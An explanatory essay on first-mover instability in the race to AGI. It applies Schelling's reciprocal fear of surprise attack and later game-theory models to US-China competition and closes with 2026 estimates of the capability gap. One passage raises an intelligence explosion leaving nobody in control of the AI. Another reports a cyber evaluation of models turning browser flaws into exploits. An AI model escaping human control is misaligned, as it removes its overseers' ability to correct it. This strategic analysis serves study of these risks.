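# The reciprocal fear of surprise attack and the race to AGI

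## What first-mover instability means and how it applies to AI

First-mover instability occurs when the gain from moving first, or the loss from moving second, pushes rivals to act even though both would prefer that neither did. The idea comes from the nuclear strategy of the 1950s. American planners worried that a war neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted could start because each feared a surprise attack and knew that the other feared one too. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and modeled it mathematically in 1958.

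Strategists have since applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. (An executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the U.S. federal government's preferred term for AI in general, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.) They worry that a state which expects its rival's lead to become permanent may do something dangerous to avoid losing, and that the rival, expecting this, may do something dangerous sooner.

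### First strikes and what survives them

A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them, so that the attacker can tolerate any remaining retaliation. A second-strike capability is the ability to survive such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When both sides have this capability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It is fairly stable because neither side can save itself by striking first.

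*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that nuclear weapons do not bring this calm by themselves, because deterrence depends on what survives an attack. Albert Wohlstetter worked at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the air force. Many commentators of the late 1950s assumed that once both sides owned nuclear weapons, no sane government would attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles with warheads, and the United States only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, an attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the ten bombs would be delivered. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the crater itself, the chance of one surviving an attack on that scale would be about one in a million.

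Survival was also only one of six requirements on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. It must meet all six, and strength in one often makes another harder to meet. Submarines, for example, are hard to find, but in 1958 they were also hard to reach with an order to fire.

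Wohlstetter also did not think that the prospect of retaliation alone decides whether a government attacks. A government weighs the risk of striking against the risk of waiting, which includes the chance that the other side attacks first. A Hudson Institute text on American bomber and missile forces explains that vulnerable American forces would tempt the Russians to attack, and would also compel them to, since the Russians might reason that the Americans, knowing their own weakness, were about to strike first.

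*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* gives a rough measure of first-mover instability. The Soviet penalty for waiting is the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union by striking first, minus the damage it could do by striking second. The American penalty is calculated in the same way, and the two are multiplied together. If each side could do 100 units of damage striking first and only 10 striking second, the product is 90 × 90 = 8,100, and the balance is very unstable. Under MAD, each side can do 100 units either way, so both penalties and their product are zero.

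Because the formula uses multiplication, its result is also zero when only one side loses by waiting. By this measure, the period of American nuclear superiority counts as stable, although the United States could then have struck first and suffered little in return. The formula accounts for mutual fear but leaves out the opportunity that only one side has, which is a serious omission when applying it to a race in which one side may pull far ahead.

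### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the other side is about to attack, and preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The usual example of preemption is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because the Israeli government feared an Iraqi nuclear bomb some years off rather than an imminent attack.

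Preemption and prevention call for different remedies. If a government is about to strike only because it expects to be attacked tomorrow, convincing evidence that nobody plans to attack it can remove the motive. Such evidence does little to reassure a government that fears what its rival will be able to do in five years, because a rival that is peaceful today may change its mind once it is stronger.

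Writing on AI muddles the terms. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns of "preemptive war" by a state that wants to keep another from achieving threatening AI capabilities. By the definitions above, that is preventive war, and Karl Mueller, a political scientist, calls it that in the same volume. Mueller considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to an AGI race. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers that feared subjugation by a rival have sometimes launched preventive wars.

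### Who is racing, and for what

Companies do most AGI development, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the leaders, and the United States and China are the most important states. Governments encourage their own developers and hinder their rivals'. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites American export controls and investment restrictions, and the White House's AI action plan of July 2025. It also mentions that Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race.

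President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed. It is easy to say this without acting on it, but the statements fit the pattern of first-mover instability fairly well, since several of the people leading the race say they would prefer everyone to slow down.

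China's aims are less clear. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy what works and use it better. A state with that plan would have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to attack them.

The argument that whoever builds AGI first will win lasting dominance usually rests on speed. An AI that can do AI research could improve its successor, which could improve the next one faster still, so a small lead would grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", a line that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes as typical of the case for racing. Mueller lists four powers that AGI's advocates expect it to confer: offensive weapons and cyber tools that no one can defend against, defences good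 enough to stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's political system. A state with the first two might no longer need to fear its rival's second strike. It would then have a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Whether any real lead could be that large is disputed.

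### Two games

Game theorists have two standard models for situations in which rivals would do better if both held back. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would have been better off staying silent. The other model is the assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to chase a hare is better off doing the same.

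Abraham and colleagues built a model of the AGI race that can become either game. Two countries each choose, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country is certain to reach AGI first and gets a payoff A, while the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

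Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. These numbers are only for illustration. With a shared cost of 1, the expected payoffs look like this, Country 1's first:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Country 2 holds to the baseline, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by not; if Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by not. Trust is no help here, because even a country certain of its rival's restraint would accelerate. Now raise the shared cost to 3:

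| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game. A country that expects its rival to show restraint now prefers restraint too, for a payoff of 6 rather than 5. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still prefers to accelerate, for a payoff of 3 rather than 1, because the rival's acceleration already endangers both countries and holding back would only add a likely defeat. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other.

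The switch between the games comes where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating against a rival who does not. In the example that gain is 2. In an assurance game, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than this gain divided by the shared cost. That threshold is two thirds when the cost is 3 and one fifth when the cost is 10, so a very frightening technology would make restraint possible even between governments that hardly trust each other.

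That conclusion depends on an assumption that Abraham and colleagues point out, that both countries see the same risks. Without it, one optimistic government is enough to start the race. A government that puts the shared cost at 1 will accelerate no matter what. Its rival may put the cost at 3 and badly want mutual restraint, but it will accelerate too once it expects the first government to do so.

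### Three ways of moving first

"Moving first" means building faster in these games and attacking in a nuclear crisis. Writing on AI uses the phrase for both, and for a possible third act after the race is over, so it helps to distinguish the three.

One option is to attack a rival's AI programme. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip plants, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them, and possible means, including missiles, cyberattacks and assassination. A state that is losing the race has the strongest temptation to attack, though a leader might also attack to keep its lead. The attacker must act before the rival finishes, and it would mostly gain time while risking retaliation and perhaps a major war. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also models this choice and finds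 a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, yet each does best by sabotaging the other.

Another way to move first is to accelerate, or to deploy a system before it is safe. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the pressure to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI "simply to prevent the rival from deploying first". Unlike a successful surprise attack, this may ruin the mover even if the rival does nothing, because the danger comes from the mover's own system. Leaders and laggards both feel this pressure, and so do companies. Brundage observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

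The remaining act is for the winner of the race to use its lead to disarm or coerce everyone else. The winner may be able to do this only for a short time before others catch up, so it has an incentive to act while the lead lasts. Of the three acts, this is the closest to a nuclear first strike, and Wohlstetter's test of what the victim could still do afterwards applies directly. If the victim could still destroy the winner's cities, the winner has much less reason to try.

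Fear of that last act makes the other two more likely. A government that thought a finished lead was worth only money and prestige would be unlikely to bomb a data centre or release a system it could not control. Brundage warns that a government that expects a rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information. Leaders act on what they believe AGI will do, as Mueller stresses, so this expectation might start a war even if no one could ever build such an AI.

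## Schelling's model of mutual fear

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. The householder has the same reasons to shoot first, even though neither man wants a gunfight.

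Schelling (1960) used this story in *The Strategy of Conflict* to introduce the idea that fear might multiply. A temptation to strike first that is too weak by itself to move either man might grow as each imagines the other's suspicions. The chapter began as a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), in which Schelling asked whether two rational players could be "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other". He wanted to know whether calm people who understood their predicament could reason their way into shooting each other, as frightened people can do by mistake.

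The same problem can arise between unarmed people who are not enemies. Two business partners have the same payoffs as the householder and the burglar if each is slightly tempted to run off with the joint funds and each suspects that the other suspects them.

Schelling first tried writing the suspicions down as a list of probabilities. P₁ is the chance that the other man really prefers to shoot, P₂ the chance that he thinks I really prefer to, P₃ the chance that he thinks I think he does, and so on. The overall chance that he shoots is then

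1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

If every term were 10 percent, ten layers of suspicion would bring the danger to 65 percent, and further layers would bring it close to certainty. The 10 percent figure is arbitrary, however, because no term in the series can be derived from the one before it. Each is a separate guess about what someone is thinking, and the series ends only when the guesser stops adding terms. Schelling dropped it because he wanted a model in which each player's expectations followed from the other's.

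### The matrix and its threshold

His replacement has two players who each choose whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to both. A player who attacks a rival that does not attack gets h, the gain from surprise, and the victim gets −h. If both attack, both get 0. With Schelling's value of 0.5 for h, the payoffs are these, Country 1's first:

| | Country 2: holds back | Country 2: attacks |
|---|---|---|
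| **Country 1: holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Country 1: attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Schelling's model is an assurance game because each player values peace more than even a successful surprise attack. Schelling assumed that the players would choose peace if both could see that it was the best outcome for each of them.

He then added the source of the fear. Each player has a baseline attack probability P, the chance that it attacks although its own interest is not to. P can stand for an irrational leader, an accident, or a mistake about what the player really wants. Schelling assumed that both players know both probabilities, and that each knows the other knows them. (Game theorists call this common knowledge.)

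A decision to hold back is now only a decision to attack with probability P, so the payoffs need recomputing. Suppose that P is 0.2 for both. If both choose restraint, the chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance of attacking alone and the chance of suffering a surprise are equal, so their payoffs cancel out, and a simultaneous attack is worth nothing. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.64. A country that deliberately attacks a rival that has chosen restraint gets 0.5 in the 80 percent of cases where the rival sticks to its choice, or 0.4 on average. The same arithmetic for other values of P gives the following payoffs to one country:

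| P for both countries | Both choose restraint | Attack a restrained rival | Restraint against an attacker | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

At 0.2, peace is worth less than before but still more than attacking, so both countries hold back. At 0.8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 0, although they would have got 0.04 if both had held back.

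The point where the game changes is easy to derive. Take a country whose rival has chosen restraint but will attack anyway with probability P. Holding back yields 1 if the rival sticks to its choice and −h if it does not, which is (1 − P) − Ph on average. Attacking yields h if the rival holds back and 0 if it does not, or (1 − P)h. Restraint is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h,

and the terms in Ph cancel to leave **P < 1 − h**. With h at 0.5, each country can tolerate a rival with up to a 50 percent chance of attacking for no good reason. The country's own P does not enter, because its choice makes no difference on the occasions when it attacks regardless.

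The 50 percent limit is surprisingly high, and it depends on the assumption that the victim loses only as much as the attacker gains. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, drop that assumption and define P as the chance that the rival is a type that always attacks. If the victim loses l, the limit on P is (1 − h)/(1 − h + l). With h still at 0.5 and l at 4.5, peace is impossible once either side puts P above 10 percent.

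### Why fear does not compound

The two probabilities do not push each other up, although Schelling expected them to. When both are 0.2, the chance that somebody attacks is 36 percent, the same as if neither country had ever thought about the other's fears. Each country has considered the other's unreliability and decided that it is not a good enough reason to attack. Each can also see that the other has decided the same, so neither becomes more afraid.

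If either probability crosses the threshold, both countries attack at once. Suppose a steady country has a P of 0.2 and an erratic one has a P of 0.8. The steady country would get −0.14 from mutual restraint and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks in self-defence. The erratic country would have preferred mutual restraint, but it can work out that the steady country will attack, so it attacks too. The erratic country also loses more when restraint fails. When its P is 0.5, just below the threshold, mutual restraint is worth 0.55 to it and only 0.25 to the steady country. If its P rises slightly further, both countries attack and get zero.

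Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn, with each turn standing for one cycle of "he thinks I think". If a rival has a 5 percent chance of attacking irrationally at every turn, the total danger is 49 percent over thirteen turns and 51 percent over fourteen. With h at 0.5, a player never chooses to attack when facing thirteen turns but attacks at the first opportunity when facing fourteen. A longer game is more dangerous only because it contains more chances for an irrational attack, so its length makes no difference if the total risk stays the same.

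The chance of a shot can rise step by step if the householder's fear makes his finger more likely to slip and the burglar sees this and becomes more nervous himself. A government that decides by vote may behave similarly, since each increase in danger persuades a few more members to vote for an attack. But a single rational player either attacks or does not, and has no reason to become slightly more likely to attack.

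According to the historian Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, this result disappointed Schelling, a trained Keynesian economist who was looking for something like the multiplier, by which a small increase in spending raises incomes and so leads to more spending. He replaced the matrix with a second model, in which each side adjusts an imperfect warning system, and which produced the feedback he wanted.

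The matrix result is still useful because it shows the conditions a spiral requires. Two rational players do not frighten each other into war if they know each other's probabilities and trust each other to pick the better outcome when there is one. Both conditions are hard to meet. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when P is tiny, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out for their version, because a player who is sure that the other will attack does best to attack. Schelling simply assumed that sensible players would avoid that equilibrium.

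### How a weaker player can be safer

In a footnote, Schelling allowed for attacks that fail to achieve surprise. If each side's attack has probability Q of achieving surprise, and an attack that fails to do so is worth 0 to both sides, the expected gain from attacking and the expected loss from being attacked both shrink from h to Qh. The condition for peace becomes **P < 1 − Qh**. With h at 0.5, cutting Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit on P from 0.5 to 0.75.

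The extension also covers prizes that are worth more than peace. If h is 1.2 and surprise is certain, both players attack however reliable they are. If surprise works only half the time, the expected gain is 0.6, and peace can survive if P is below 0.4. A government that believed victory would bring it lasting dominance could still hold back if it doubted that the attack would work.

A player can even gain by reducing its own Q while its rival's stays the same. If a steady country has a P of 0.2 and an erratic one has a P of 0.6, the steady country gets 0.12 from mutual restraint and 0.2 from attacking a restrained rival, so it attacks. The erratic country foresees this and attacks as well, and both get 0. If the steady country loses its ability to achieve surprise while the erratic country keeps its own, attacking gives the steady country 0 and restraint gives it 0.08, so it holds back.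 The erratic country then has no attack to preempt and gets 0.56.

The steady country would have attacked mostly in self-defence, but also in the hope of catching a rival that was not attacking. Without that hope, it can tolerate a rival whose P is as high as 1/(1 + h), or two thirds, instead of one half. The erratic country must be able to see the change, or it will still expect an attack. Schelling compared the two countries to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they cannot do business without it.

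The same limit of two thirds appears if the rival can see an attack coming in time to answer it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sequential game, the second player observes the first player's move before replying and always answers an attack with an attack, so attacking first gains nothing. Being able to move first then makes peace easier to keep. With Schelling's payoffs, this holds as long as the second player recognizes restraint at least two thirds of the time.

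### When each side has to guess

Governments do not know each other's probability of attack. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, treated it as an estimate in each government's mind. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked how likely Soviet leaders would have to think an American attack before they preferred to strike first. He called the answer the critical risk:

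critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first)

With Schelling's payoffs, Ellsberg's model gives a limit of 0.5/1.5, or one third, which is lower than Schelling's own limit of one half. It is lower because Ellsberg gave a government that strikes the full value of striking first even if the other side attacks at the same time, while in Schelling's model the attacker then gets nothing.

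Ellsberg used the formula to criticise a plan to put medium-range American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Adding these missiles could weaken deterrence. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly reduce its payoff from striking first, but they would do it a lot of harm if the United States fired them first. Suppose they lower the Soviet payoff from striking first from 0.5 to 0.45, and from being struck first from −0.5 to −1.75. The critical risk then falls from one third to one fifth. Soviet leaders would need less evidence of an American attack to start a war, even though they would want one less than before.

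The missiles would also make an American first strike more attractive, giving Soviet leaders reason to think one more likely. If American planners noticed this, they would think a Soviet attack more likely, and Soviet leaders might notice that in turn. Ellsberg credited Schelling with the idea of this feedback and thought it most important when both critical risks were low. He did not prove that the feedback must end in war. He assumed that each government compares expected payoffs using its own estimates, and he chose not to treat the two decisions as a single game, so his framework does not determine where the estimates settle.

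### Contagion among governments that want peace

Four decades later, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) gave such a proof in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. They modelled two governments that decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. A government that builds incurs a cost c, which only it knows and which may be political or moral as well as financial. If it builds alone, it also gains a small advantage μ. If only its rival builds, it loses d. If neither builds, both get 0.

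The model assumes that the two costs are independent, so a government learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own. It also assumes that both governments know the range of possible costs and how likely each is. Finally, it assumes that d is larger than any possible cost, so every government would build if it were certain that its rival would. Only a government whose cost is below μ would build if it knew that its rival would not.

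An example with invented numbers shows how fear spreads. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, d is 10 and μ is 0.08. One government in a hundred has a cost below 0.08 and builds no matter what. A government facing a 1 percent chance of losing 10 will also build if its own cost is below about 0.18, so the share of builders rises to 2.2 percent. The chance of facing a builder is now 2.2 percent, so governments with costs up to 0.3 will build too. The share rises to 3.8 percent, then 5.7 percent, and by the fifteenth step every possible government builds. The arms race is certain, although there is a 98 percent chance that both governments would have preferred that neither build.

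In Schelling's matrix, a 1 percent chance of irrational attack was harmless. Here it is enough to spread fear to every government, because no government knows its rival's cost. A government with a cost just above those of the aggressive ones might join them, and so might the government with the next higher cost. Baliga and Sjöström's exact condition for the fear to reach every government is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c, where F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is c or less. Evenly spread costs always satisfy this condition. If nearly all the governments in the example had costs between 4 and 8, the fear would stop spreading at once, because a danger of 1 or 2 percent is not enough to make a government spend 4.

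The spiral therefore requires both governments to have considerable doubt about how much the other dislikes arming. If it is common knowledge how much one government dislikes arming, and the chance that its rival is irredeemably aggressive is small, there is almost always an equilibrium in which the peaceful governments do not arm.

### Whether talking helps

Talking before they decide might not help the governments. Each wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and it loses nothing by claiming peaceful intentions. They might all be expected to make that claim, and then nobody would have a reason to listen.

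Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. In their equilibrium, governments can present themselves as doves or as hawks. Ordinary governments, which dislike arming, present themselves as doves, and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to arm against an unsuspecting rival. Moderately tough governments mainly want to match their rival, so they present themselves as hawks to make its response predictable. If both governments present themselves as hawks, neither builds, because each can tell that the other isn't one of the most aggressive. If one presents itself as a hawk and the other as a dove, both build. If both present themselves as doves, the ordinary ones hold back and accept a small risk of betrayal. When governments that always prefer to build are rare enough, talk lowers the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

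Baliga and Sjöström offer historical parallels for the sincere and the insincere dove. In 1912 Britain tried to prevent a naval race through friendly talks, and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British, with no intention of keeping to it.

Talk helps only within narrow limits, most of which Baliga and Sjöström state. There are other equilibria in which nobody believes what the others say and the arms race goes ahead. Talk also cannot fix a faulty warning system. If striking first brings a large advantage, governments may want to attack even a rival they know to be peaceful, so reassurance has no effect. Baliga and Sjöström say that in that case their findings on talk do not apply to decisions to start a war.

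Failed talks may also do harm. In the model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), costly peace messages make the outbreak of conflict less likely. But if conflict breaks out anyway and the messages may leak, the conflict lasts longer, because there is now a public record of a failed reconciliation.

### Doubt about the situation itself

Whereas Baliga and Sjöström's governments are unsure about each other, *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008), a working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2010, models governments that are unsure how much peace is worth to both of them. In each period, both governments privately receive slightly inaccurate estimates of that value and then choose peace or attack. If both choose peace, they collect its value and play again. Any attack ends the game with fixed payoffs: F for a government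 that strikes first, W if both strike together, and S for a government that suffers a surprise attack, where F > W > S.

If both governments knew the value of peace exactly, peace could last as long as permanent peace was worth at least F. Only the temptation to attack a peaceful rival would matter, which Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the predatory incentive. Once the readings differ, each government has to worry that the other has seen something worse. The preemptive incentive, W − S, now matters too. For two equally armed governments, peace survives only if

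value of permanent peace − F > W − S.

This holds even when the errors in the readings become vanishingly small. Schelling's payoffs are exactly on the boundary, since 1 − 0.5 equals 0 − (−0.5). If the rivals' readings differ slightly, peace collapses at any h above one half, even when P is zero. Without those differences, Schelling's matrix would still allow peace at an h of 0.7, even between rivals whose P was 29 percent.

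*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) gives the clearest explanation of why such small errors matter. In its model, each country receives a slightly inaccurate reading of whether military technology favours attack or defence. A country whose reading favours defence by more than the margin of error knows that peace is better than attacking a peaceful rival. If the reading is more than twice the margin, it knows that its rival knows this too. At three times the margin, it knows that its rival knows that it knows. Schelling had given up on such a series because nothing generated its terms, but in this model the margin of error does. A country will cooperate only if it is fairly confident at every step, and no reading is high enough to satisfy an endless number of steps, so neither country ever cooperates.

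Acharya and Ramsay assume that hostility is the safer choice for a country that thinks its rival is as likely to cooperate as not. If cooperation is the safer choice, mutual cooperation can survive. Under their assumption, they find that announcements by one country make no difference, and that an exchange in which each side can send only two messages also fails if restraint is only slightly better than exploiting a peaceful rival. They could not prove that talk always fails. They think their model fits 1914, when governments disagreed about the advantage of attacking, better than 1939, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order.

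In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, adding weapons to both sides can make peace either more or less secure. They assume that more weapons make every kind of war worse for both sides. With full information this always helps, because it lowers F. With differing readings it can backfire if the new weapons are especially bad for the victim of a surprise. Rearranged, the condition for peace is that F + W − S must be less than the value of permanent peace, which is 1 in this invented example:

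| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | F + W − S | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.45 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 0.35 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 1.05 | No |
| Annihilating | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | Yes |

Intermediate weapons make even a successful surprise attack less attractive than it was with weaker weapons, but they still destroy the peace because they make being attacked by surprise so much worse. Annihilating weapons restore peace because it no longer matters who fires first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons may have kept the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic rifles have contributed to civil wars in Africa.

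Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. When governments are unequally armed, peace requires the product of what each would lose by attacking a peaceful rival to exceed the product of their preemptive incentives. The second product closely resembles the Cold War index that multiplied each side's penalty for waiting. The first accounts for the opportunity open to a stronger side, which that index left out. When one government is overwhelmingly stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack and its rival has little to gain from launching one, so peace can hold where two equals would have fought. But if the stronger government would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, peace fails however little either side fears a surprise. The weaker government must therefore keep enough weapons to ensure that such an attack would leave the stronger one worse off.

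## Whether an AI lead would be decisive, and what could answer it

Schelling's gain from surprise, h, measures how decisive an AI lead would be. In an AI race, h is what the winner would gain by disarming or coercing the loser. It depends on how far ahead the winner gets and what the loser can still do to the winner. If the loser can do nothing, h might exceed 1, the value of peace.

### How a short lead could become a large one

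In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that using AI to do AI research would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

Suppose that capability grows by 10 percent every month. A rival six months behind always has a little more than half of the leader's capability. Now suppose that growth speeds up, as in an example of Ord's, from 10 percent in the first month to 20 in the second and 30 in the third. If this continues, capability after t months is e^(0.05t²) times what it was at the start, and the same six-month lag produces a much bigger gap:

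| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 1,339 | 6 | 221 |
| 18 | 10.9 million | 1,339 | 8,103 |

The rival has made no mistake here. It is on the same path as the leader, six months late.

In some economic models of AI research, capability grows to infinity by a fixed date. A lead of one day would then be decisive, because on the last day the leader would pull infinitely far ahead. Ord thinks such growth is harder to achieve than those models suggest. Every round of improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time, and no finite number of rounds can produce infinite capability. An infinite number could fit into a finite period only if the rounds kept getting shorter. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, they would all be over within four years.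 Real rounds probably cannot shrink forever. Designing a successor to today's best chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can redesign the software around it in seconds, but those improvements soon run out if the AI itself stays the same.

Ord finds it more plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaced human researchers, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then level off near some ceiling. The lead would grow during the speed-up and shrink once the leader neared the ceiling, if the follower could reach the same one. But some of the ceilings Ord lists depend on the type of chip, the training data or the AI that started the process, so a follower could level off at a lower ceiling.

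The ratios in the table also depend on how one measures capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Nobody knows what ratio it would take to find every Chinese submarine, so even a ratio of 221 may not be decisive.

### What wears a lead down

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt an assumption that people who want to win the race tend to make, that at some capability level AI gives its owner control over everyone one level below. Perhaps a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and it is hard to get fifteen levels ahead of a rival that can copy your advances.

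Much of the copying is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. Some models are free to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

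Theft would be quicker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can keep out the best-resourced states. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would probably take more than a few months.

A rival that steals the leader's model still needs the chips and staff to run it, and the copy becomes outdated as the leader builds newer models. One theft may keep the rival close for some time if a new generation takes a year, but if it takes a week, the rival has to steal again every week. Theft is therefore least useful in a fast intelligence explosion, which is when a lead would be most dangerous.

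To be decisive, a lead in AI also has to be turned into military strength. The political scientist James Fearon points out in Kreps and colleagues that an AI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people still have to build the factories, make thousands of small design decisions and train an army to use the result. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country makes its defence industry radically more efficient, and that this depends more on government and society than on AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, which limits how fast even a very capable AI could produce weapons.

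They also think an intelligence explosion fast enough to produce a decisive lead might leave nobody in control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. This risk should make winning the race less attractive, but only to a government that believes the risk is real.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these arguments conclusive. In their illustrative payoffs, they cut the value of racing against a restrained rival from 4 to 3, the same value as mutual restraint, which is enough to remove the prisoner's dilemma. These numbers only express their ranking of the outcomes.

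### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

Most estimates put Chinese models between four and eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The U.S. government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The lag may be shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

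Other figures suggest near equality. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures are consistent with the estimates in months, since a few points on a benchmark can take months to gain.

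The size of the gap also depends on the task. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was typical of the reaction. A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the best American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

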